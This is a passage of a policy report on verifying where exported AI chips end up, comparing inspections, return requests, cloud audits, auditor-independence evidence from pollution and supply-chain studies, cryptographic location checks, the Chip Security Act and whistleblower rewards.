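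To trace a chip through documents, the auditor follows its serial number from the manufacturer to the final building, comparing contracts, invoices, carrier tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. Certifiers already do something similar for commodities such as timber and palm oil. The carrier's data is the most useful because the customer did not write it. The trail tends to end where the chips pass to a foreign reseller, whose records the auditor may have no right to see. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. In most of the prosecuted AI chip cases, the alleged diversion happened later in the supply chain, so document tracing would have missed it.

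Fixed cameras let an auditor watch a site without travelling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to monitor nuclear material. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras whose footage can be traced cryptographically to the device that took it, each placed in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen.

In a video walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. But the auditor can't handle the equipment, so a replica with lights and a fan might be more convincing on video than in person. Video walkthroughs would make sense as a follow-up to a good physical inspection.

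Any method that starts from a list of declared machines can miss undeclared ones. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which, according to Avellar and Grunewald, contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed reportedly had the same weakness as those early inspections, because they started from an incomplete count.

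**Return requests.** BIS or an auditor would choose serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established carrier. A chip that arrived late or not at all would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald draw on an earlier Center for a New American Security report on chip smuggling (CNAS 2023).

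With this method, nobody has to enter the data centre, and staff can examine the chip in a secure room instead of in a noisy hall with the customer's representative beside them. The staff would need training, since a smuggler could put the requested serial number on a different chip.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, and return requests would add only a small fraction to the number replaced. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year. Their argument is true only for large fleets. At that rate, an owner with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 60 requests would add 13%. An owner with 2,000 chips would replace nine, and 60 requests would be almost seven times as many. BIS would have to request fewer chips from each small buyer and assess those buyers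 as a group. This could show that chips are going missing in a country, but it wouldn't give much assurance about any single company. BIS could also lend owners replacement chips from a reserve stock.

Two days is also long enough to fly a chip back from southern China to Malaysia. Returning one chip would be easy, but returning dozens on demand would mean repeatedly taking apart a working cluster, and the cluster's owner might not cooperate.

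BIS has no registry of who owns each chip, and return requests need one. A registry would also let BIS notice when two companies report the same serial number, or when a buyer has far more chips than its data centre could hold. Resales abroad would be hard to record, because BIS depends on resellers and foreign governments to report them.

An audit of know-your-customer (KYC) work reviews whether the seller's compliance team found out who owns the customer and where the chips will run, and how it resolved any red flags. The seller then files the report with BIS in a standard format. Avellar and Grunewald would require a report for any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in a year. Because a seller might fail to report such a customer, BIS's software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records and flag any that were missing.

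Even without any skill at spotting forgeries, an independent auditor at Super Micro could have asked who requested the release of each hold on Company-1's shipments and who chose the inspector.

Auditing every seller and distributor the same way could waste most of the effort. The Senate subcommittee that studied chips in Russian weapons recommended that manufacturers audit all their distributors every year. Carlson and Huneke object that easy, scripted audits of everyone will barely reduce diversion if a few bad actors account for most of it. They suggest looking at sales over time to see which new customers "picked up the slack" after export controls ended sales elsewhere. An outside auditor could use this test to decide which customers' files to read first.

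Counting chips does not reveal who rents them through the cloud. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald therefore treated audits of cloud capacity as something for the future, but the November 2026 rule made such audits immediately useful.

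In the audit they describe, the provider works out how much computing each customer has done:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

A thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days at 40% of that speed. The auditor would check this total against allocation logs and bills.

However, the new rule limits capacity rather than total work. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies, or others headquartered in embargoed countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is BIS's measure of processing power, on which an H200 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H200s. A data centre that rented 2,000 H200s to Chinese customers for one day would exceed the threshold,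 while one that rented them 700 for a year would not, even though it would provide over a hundred times as much computing. Auditors would therefore need to check how many chips were available to these customers at any one time, as well as the yearly total.

Customers could also divide their work among several providers, so no single provider's records would show the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The rule already adds together capacity at linked data centres. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, and BIS could make an outside audit a condition of the licence.

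### Outside checks already in use

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, pleaded guilty in 2017 over shipments of American technology to Iran, and a federal court in Texas appointed a monitor to oversee its compliance. In 2018 BIS banned it from receiving American exports because it had made false statements about disciplining the employees involved. To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and senior management, and accepted a team of compliance coordinators for ten years, whom BIS chose and ZTE paid.

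A settlement monitor has one important advantage over the auditors in Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, because the company under examination does not choose the monitor. BIS did not impose a monitor on Applied Materials, which will audit itself. But a monitor starts work only after the government has caught a company breaking the law, and oversees that company's own exports and procedures. A monitor at a server maker might improve the company's KYC checks without ever visiting a customer's data centre.

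BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User status, which lets an approved data centre receive chips without a separate licence for each order. Before any chips ship under this status, BIS examines the applicant's security, its record of complying with export law and any ties to foreign militaries or intelligence services. Under BIS's application requirements, the applicant must keep records and agree to visits by US officials. BIS may also ask the host country's government for assurances.

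The inventory log and twice-yearly reports that BIS requires give an inspector a list of the site's machines. Most other sites have no such list. But the company writes these records itself, and nobody independent has to check them between official visits. Aarne and Grunewald's auditors could do that, and the two systems would probably work better together than either would alone. The details of the BIS programme may change, because BIS revised it in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and has now rescinded most of that rule.

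The testing required for H200-class sales to China covers the chips but not the buyer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an outside laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab tests a sample of the chips to confirm that their processing power, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the levels stated in the licence application. In a press release, BIS (2026) said the testing verifies "performance and security", but the rule's requirements for the lab concern performance.

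Some of the rule's terms would suit export auditors well. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it may not benefit from the export beyond its fee. It chooses its own sample. BIS can withdraw the lab's qualification at any time and for any reason. If that happens, the lab's clients lose their case-by-case licence review until they find another lab.

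The reporting arrangements are weaker. The exporter chooses the lab, receives the certificate and passes it to BIS. The rule does not require the lab to tell BIS about a batch that fails. This may not matter much for chips, because another lab can repeat the measurements, but it would matter a great deal for an inspection abroad, where missing servers might be back in place before anyone else visits. An export auditor should therefore send its findings to BIS before it sends them to the exporter.

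### Getting in, and finding the people

A private auditor would enter a data centre under a contract with its owner, whereas a BIS officer generally needs the host government's agreement. Routine visits in Malaysia or Singapore should therefore be easier for an auditor to arrange, especially if the firm has local staff. A government might still object to a private company enforcing American law on its territory and sending the results to Washington.

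Auditors face much greater obstacles in China. Carlson and Huneke note that the Chinese government has made it harder for its nationals to help with other countries' compliance requirements, even outside China. The US Department of Homeland Security already says that audits may not be a credible source of information about forced labour in Xinjiang. Carlson and Huneke warn that the Commerce Department could take the same view of export audits in China. BIS should therefore be slow to accept a private audit as the main safeguard for H200s sold there.

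Data-centre owners also have secrets to protect. A rack map and a list of serial numbers would show how much computing power each tenant has, and the records for a cloud audit would identify the provider's customers. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the burden by auditing only cloud customers above a certain size. An auditor can also do a lot without seeing a tenant's models or data, such as checking that a chip is real. BIS would have to forbid auditors from using what they learn in other work, particularly if they also advise chip companies.

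Finding enough inspectors should be manageable. Ten pairs of inspectors, each making two visits a week for 45 weeks a year, could cover the 840 visits that a million chips would need. Testing companies already employ people who inspect industrial equipment around the world, and training twenty of them to test AI servers would be a modest task.

BIS's staffing may be a tighter limit. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it. They say BIS can probably do this with its current resources, partly because it already vets companies and handles reports for the validated end-user programme. But BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its workforce, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing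 staff*, and fourteen people would be about 3% of the remaining staff.

BIS would need staff to act on what the auditors found. The Commerce Department's inspector general has already criticised BIS for reviewing its own inspections late, and a private audit programme could produce hundreds more reports a year. If BIS can't investigate them all promptly, it could at least suspend a buyer's licence exception automatically after a failed audit.

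## Do hired outside auditors report what they find?

When companies choose and pay their own outside auditors, the auditors often leave out much of what they should report. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors eliminated about 80% of the false reports. The export-auditor proposal would let importers choose and pay their inspectors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

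### The usual system in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required a yearly audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires a private firm, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measures pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, then reports to the factory and the state regulator.

On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that submitted inaccurate reports could lose its certification. A plant that didn't submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity.

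*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit that would often have cost around $800 to do properly. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

### The experiment

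The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that they identified as eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
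- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

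Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old system. The auditors at those plants did not know anyone might check their work, so the researchers could compare their ordinary reports with independent readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, which would let a plant pass without looking unusually clean.

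| All pollutants, second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Approximate share of violations hidden | Two thirds | One in seven |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms.

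Hiding violations on this scale would make a chip audit unreliable. In the earlier example, checking 60 chips gave an inspector a 95% chance of noticing that 5% were missing. If inspectors reported only a third of the losses they noticed, BIS would have about a 32% chance of learning of the missing chips, compared with 81% if they reported six out of seven.

### Did honest reports reduce pollution?

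About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

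The size of the effect is less certain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But the pattern makes sense, and it suggests that honest auditors will deter few smugglers if BIS doesn't act on their reports.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes because every plant under the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each change alone.

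The evidence that accuracy pay helped is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. This evidence is not experimental, since something else could have changed at those plants at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also mattered. Among plants under the old system, reports were more accurate when the audit firm had recently had another client's readings checked.

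The changes probably also depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more, or share it with the client. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win business despite occasional checks. And if the regulator assigns auditors but sets their fee too low, they can't afford to take the measurements.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the effect of random assignment alone. Italian municipalities need an outside auditor to approve their accounts, and until 2011 mayors could choose the auditor. The government then introduced a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that switched early with those that switched later.

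Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. The improvement came from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

Mayors could not control when their municipality switched, so this is strong observational evidence. But Vannutelli measured the municipalities' finances, not whether the auditors told the truth, and Italian auditors also advise the municipalities they check. An earlier version of the study found larger effects with more expert auditors, so BIS would want to draw only from qualified firms. It should also expect importers to lobby against the draw, since Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their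 audit committees in 2019.

### Factory audits in supply chains

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

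In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories don't explain these results. However, nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. The study also treats more recorded violations as a sign of a better audit, which is reasonable if auditors rarely invent violations.

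*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, but those with higher degrees did not find significantly more. A course on telling a working server from a replica would probably help chip auditors more than an engineering doctorate would.

Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, found that suppliers were more likely to improve when buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring. That makes sense for a factory manager who needs help fixing a fire exit. But the same approach would be dangerous in chip audits, because telling a smuggler why they failed an inspection would help them pass the next one.

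### Why a brand's own auditors found more

An auditor can be independent of the company it audits and still not do a thorough audit. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, analysed 11,099 audits of factories supplying one clothing and home-goods brand. The brand chose and paid for every audit, but used its own employees for some and outside firms for the rest.

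In a comparison of similar audits, the brand's own auditors recorded 57% more new violations than the outside auditors. The factories weren't paying the outside firms, so the firms had no need to please them. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel suggest that the outside firms may have cut corners, since the brand could not easily observe their work and would suffer most of the damage from a scandal. Another possibility is that factories were less open with the outside auditors.

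A clothing brand is the factory's customer, so if its auditor finds children working there, the brand can avoid a scandal and buy its shirts elsewhere. A chip seller inspects a company that pays it, and it loses revenue if the result is bad. The brand's employees probably did well because their employer wanted to know the truth, and Palmarozzo expects the advantage to disappear if the employer would rather cover up problems. The brand's auditors therefore have more in common with BIS officers than with a chip seller's compliance team, and their success is not an argument for letting chip sellers police themselves.

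Outside auditors also recorded 21% more new violations once the brand was using its own staff as auditors in the same country. The brand could then compare the two groups' work more easily and had a credible alternative to hiring outside auditors. BIS could try to get the same effect by posting more officers in the countries where private export auditors work.

Changing the audit firm also helped. A different firm recorded about one more new violation per audit than the same firm returning with a new lead auditor, and firms that had never visited the factory found the most. Rotating only the individual inspectors would therefore miss part of the benefit.

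Palmarozzo also examined about 35,000 audits of companies' management systems, such as those for quality and workplace safety. Remote auditors recorded 25% fewer violations than auditors on site, and the gap was larger for problems that auditors usually notice by looking around. Auditors who watch a data centre by video may also miss such problems.

### What changed for financial auditors after 2002

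Before 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. After the energy company Enron collapsed, along with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit.

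But listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but that Congress left this out of the law. *Auditor Independence in Fact* reviews research with mixed findings and reports that the PCAOB has continued to worry that auditors are sometimes not independent enough.

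We can't tell from this history how much the reforms improved audits, because the reforms applied to all listed companies at once. But it suggests that public oversight alone doesn't remove the conflict of interest auditors have when their clients pay them. BIS would have the same problem if it accredited export auditors but let importers hire them.

### Rules for chip audits

None of these studies involved AI chips, so applying them to chip exports requires some analogy. The last column shows how strong the evidence is in its original field, or "analogy only" if nobody has tested the rule.

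| Rule | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| BIS assigns auditors at random, pays them fixed fees from a central fund, repeats some inspections and later adds accuracy bonuses | Gujarat | Experiment, but only for the whole package |
| Importers do not choose their auditors | Italy | Observation |
| Importers do not pay their auditors directly | Supply-chain audits | Observation |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Gujarat, second year | Observation |
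| Audit firms rotate, as well as individual inspectors | Clothing brand | Observation |
| Inspectors get training specific to AI servers | Supply-chain audits | Observation |
| Inspectors visit in person | Management-system audits | Observation |
| BIS officers work in the same countries as private auditors | Clothing brand | Observation for brands, analogy for BIS |
| A public body investigates auditors and can fine them | US financial auditing | Analogy only |
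| BIS plants errors to test auditors | Economic theory | Analogy only |

Importers could still pay for the visits through a levy to the central fund. The earlier estimate was 840 visits a year for every million chips. Repeating a fifth of them would add 168, for a total of 1,008. At $20,000 a visit, the total cost would be about $20 million a year, or $20 a chip. BIS officers could do the repeat visits themselves, since 168 is about a ninth of the end-use checks BIS already does each year.

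Accuracy bonuses for chip auditors would need a different design from those in Gujarat. More than 40% of pollution readings there were over the limit, so an auditor who always reported a clean plant would often have been wrong. If only 1% of data centres had missing chips, an auditor who reported "all present" every time without inspecting any would be right 99% of the time.

BIS could check auditors' reports by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, BIS could add the serial numbers of a few chips held at another site to the list it gives the auditor. An auditor who reported finding every chip on the list would have been careless or dishonest.

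### Smugglers prepare for inspections

These results may not transfer to chip exports, mainly because smugglers actively prepare to deceive inspectors. Most factories in these studies were hiding ordinary breaches, such as dirty wastewater or excessive working hours. They might hire a lenient auditor or tidy up before a visit, but few would build a fake factory, the equivalent of the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case.

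The Gujarat reforms made auditors more willing to report what they found, but they wouldn't help an honest auditor recognise a convincing replica. They would help more against the friendly auditor and the entertainment by the customer alleged in Super Micro's own audits, because a smuggler who doesn't know which auditor is coming has less time to win that person over.

Smugglers can also afford much larger bribes than the plants in Gujarat could. Suppose an inspector would lose $1 million in future earnings if BIS caught them lying, and there is a 20% chance of a repeat visit that exposes the lie. The expected loss is $200,000, so a slightly larger bribe could be tempting. For a smuggler, $200,000 is only 0.2% of a $100 million server order. The Gujarat plants each had less than about $2 million of capital investment and could not have paid bribes on that scale. BIS would need criminal penalties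 for bribery as well as the threat of lost work, and would need to send two inspectors from different firms to the largest sites.

The colleges in Gujarat could expose false readings by using the same methods as the auditors. On a repeat visit, a BIS officer would need a harder test than the auditor's, or the same replicas could fool them both.

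## Could chip location checks or whistleblowers reduce reliance on the seller?

Location verification estimates roughly where a chip is running from a cryptographically signed reply and the time it takes to arrive, so nobody has to visit the building. A replica server may fool an inspector who reads labels, but it can't sign the reply because it lacks a real chip's key. An employee who helped set up the replicas could also report them to BIS. Whistleblower reports don't depend on the judgement of a seller's compliance team, and neither do location checks unless the seller runs them itself, as Nvidia now does.

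### How a reply limits a chip's location

In the delay-based method that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a "landmark" server at a known address sends a chip a fresh challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs the challenge with its built-in key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

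maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The actual distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and the equipment along the way adds delay.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds could be in Malaysia or western Indonesia but not in mainland China, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is only about 140 km away. Ruling it out would take a reply within 1.4 milliseconds. The method therefore needs servers close to the data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of them near countries with a high risk of diversion.

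A slow reply is a reason to ask questions and, if the answers are poor, to send an inspector. It doesn't show that a chip is in China, because a busy network can also cause delay.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on checking where chips are, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. BIS rarely needs that precision, since it mainly wants to know which country a chip is in. A capable owner can still evade the method, so a passed check supports a claim about a chip's location but doesn't prove it.

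Experts disagree about how much that matters. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as a physical inspection. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs but have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. CSET still prefers location checks to video inspections or asking owners to post chips in, provided that inspectors follow up the leads. Avellar and Grunewald's rating looks generous, because the method's own supporters say smugglers can evade it, but the checks could still be worth a few million dollars without stopping every smuggler.

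Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the upper figure is $12.50 a chip each year, compared with about $20 for the inspections discussed earlier. Inspections cost more as the number of sites grows, while one network of servers can check many more chips at little extra cost. But these figures don't include investigating alarms, and CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

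### The blind period

A location check can't locate a chip until someone installs it, powers it on and connects it to a network. Many of the alleged diversions, including Company-1's, happened before that point. A check also could not have located the Blackwell chips that Nvidia said Megaspeed was keeping in storage.

A chip's failure to reply would be more informative if there were a deadline. For example, a rule could require each chip to reply from its declared site within 90 days of delivery, and bar sellers from shipping a customer's next order until nearly all the chips in the previous one had replied. A front company could still divert its first order, but it would struggle to get a second.

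At Super Micro, this rule would have been too slow to stop the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks, but it might have stopped many of Company-1's other orders. In the August 2025 audit, the auditor would have expected nearly 17,000 signed replies from the 2,107 servers, at eight chips each, and replicas could not have sent any. Company-1 could have explained missing replies by saying that the machines were waiting for a data centre, but it could not have used that excuse for every order.

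Honest data centre operators are often late too, so BIS would need to grant extensions, preferably after an inspection. Random return requests are a better test for chips in storage because they don't require the chips to be running.

### Nvidia's own system

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional software for companies that run large numbers of its chips. Martin reports that it is free and open-source and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Owners can use it to see all their machines in one place, monitor their health and check cryptographically for tampering. It assesses location by combining reply delays with telemetry, the readings that servers send about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

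On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Megaspeed was one, so the requirement covers the kind of customer that Nvidia handled badly in its site visits.

The requirement also leaves large gaps. The 100,000 chips already covered are fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. American companies are exempt, so it would not have applied to Hao Global or Janford Realtor, and neither are foreign buyers covered unless they are cloud companies.

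A customer that diverts chips is unlikely to connect them to Nvidia's software. Nvidia would need a complete list of the customer's chips to notice that some were missing, and it reportedly lacked such a list for Megaspeed.

### Who should run the servers?

Some chips will fail to reply for innocent reasons, so someone has to decide how many unresponsive chips should raise an alarm. If 0.1% of a customer's 100,000 chips are offline on an ordinary day, 100 won't reply. An operator that sets the alarm threshold at 200 will get few false alarms, but the customer could divert 99 chips without triggering it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to set the threshold high for a large customer.

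Nvidia also has some freedom over how to respond when a location check raises a red flag. As with any other red flag, it could accept the customer's explanation and continue selling without telling BIS. Nvidia would then have the same conflict of interest in location verification as in its site visits, although the measurements would be better.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board. That gives directors a way to hear warnings that management would rather ignore, but everyone who hears them would still work for Nvidia or sit on its board.

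Avellar and Grunewald would also have chip manufacturers set up the landmark servers, and exporters or customers start a check when BIS asks for one. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. It suggests BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party for this role.

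The third party is the better choice for both jobs. Nvidia would still have to write the firmware, but the server operator needs only the public half of each chip's key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. Nvidia could therefore hand over the checking without enabling anyone to impersonate its chips. The operator should send each alarm to BIS and Nvidia at the same time, and BIS should choose and pay the operator for the same reasons that applied to auditors.

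CSET suggests letting companies try different methods at first; BIS could then require the best one. A trial period makes sense for a new technology, but Nvidia's own system could become the default in the meantime. BIS could avoid this by having an outsider test each system with chips whose real locations only the tester knows.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to include "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. That reporting duty would have closed one of the largest gaps in the present system, in which a seller can often choose not to report its doubts.

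The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor. That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows, as far as practicable, "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

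The options for the mechanism include facility inspections and company attestations as well as signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which to require. If it accepted attestations alone, the law would change very little, since Hsu also gave Lenovo assurances about where its chips were going.

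Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because a customer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, though the department could act sooner.

The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it might also miss chips already abroad until they next change hands. BIS could cover some of these through licence conditions, and a firmware update could add delay-based checks to many chips already in use.

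The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill takes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), but negotiators may have changed the March wording. The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest of other outlets' reporting.

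### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia had put nothing in writing. But about two weeks after he spoke, Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use its own location software, so it evidently thinks some form of tracking is practical.

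Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a better objection, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can therefore help enforce a ban on moving chips, but enforcing the November 2026 limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies would require the cloud audits described earlier.

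New firmware for location checks can contain flaws, and a flaw on every exported chip could be serious. The design that Avellar and Grunewald describe limits this risk by keeping the key in secure storage and giving the location software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. Outside experts should still test it before anyone installs it on millions of chips. The results also need protection, since foreign intelligence services would want a list of where the world's AI chips are.

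Privacy depends on what the system collects. A delay check needs only the chip's identity, the time and the length of the delay, none of which reveals a customer's data or models. Telemetry can reveal more, such as when a data centre is busy. For export control, BIS could require only the delay check and leave the rest of Fleet Intelligence optional. The software is open source, so customers can also examine what it sends.

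CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. A foreign government might worry that a chip that reports to an American server could also accept commands from one. The March requirement concerns verifying where chips go, and the passage Rehman quotes does not require a way to switch them off. Congress could reassure buyers by prohibiting remote shutdown as part of the location system, and BIS could let host countries inspect the landmark servers on their territory.

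Some customers may still prefer a supplier that doesn't track its products. But buyers in Malaysia and Singapore already need a licence for advanced American chips, and many might accept an automatic check if it brought faster approval or fewer visits. Buyers in countries with no licence requirement would gain little from accepting the check.

### Paying insiders to report

Location checks also can't show who at a seller knew that a buyer was a front. An insider might know this, and may learn of a diversion while the servers are still in their boxes.

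Large deceptions need many insiders. Sun allegedly estimated that staging the August 2025 audit would take about 100 people. If each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would was 87%. The real chance was probably lower, because temporary workers may not have understood what they were moving, but a large reward would raise it.

In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) argues for rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In the largest award he cites, three insiders shared $83 million for helping to expose Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which the firm had paid $415 million to settle.

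By June 2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion under the programme, which Congress created in 2010. Awards are 10–30% of penalties, so that total corresponds to penalties of roughly $7–22 billion. The SEC might have discovered some of the misconduct anyway, so the rewards may not be responsible for all of those penalties. Grunewald says the effect on lawbreaking is understudied, but that existing research suggests the programme reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes.

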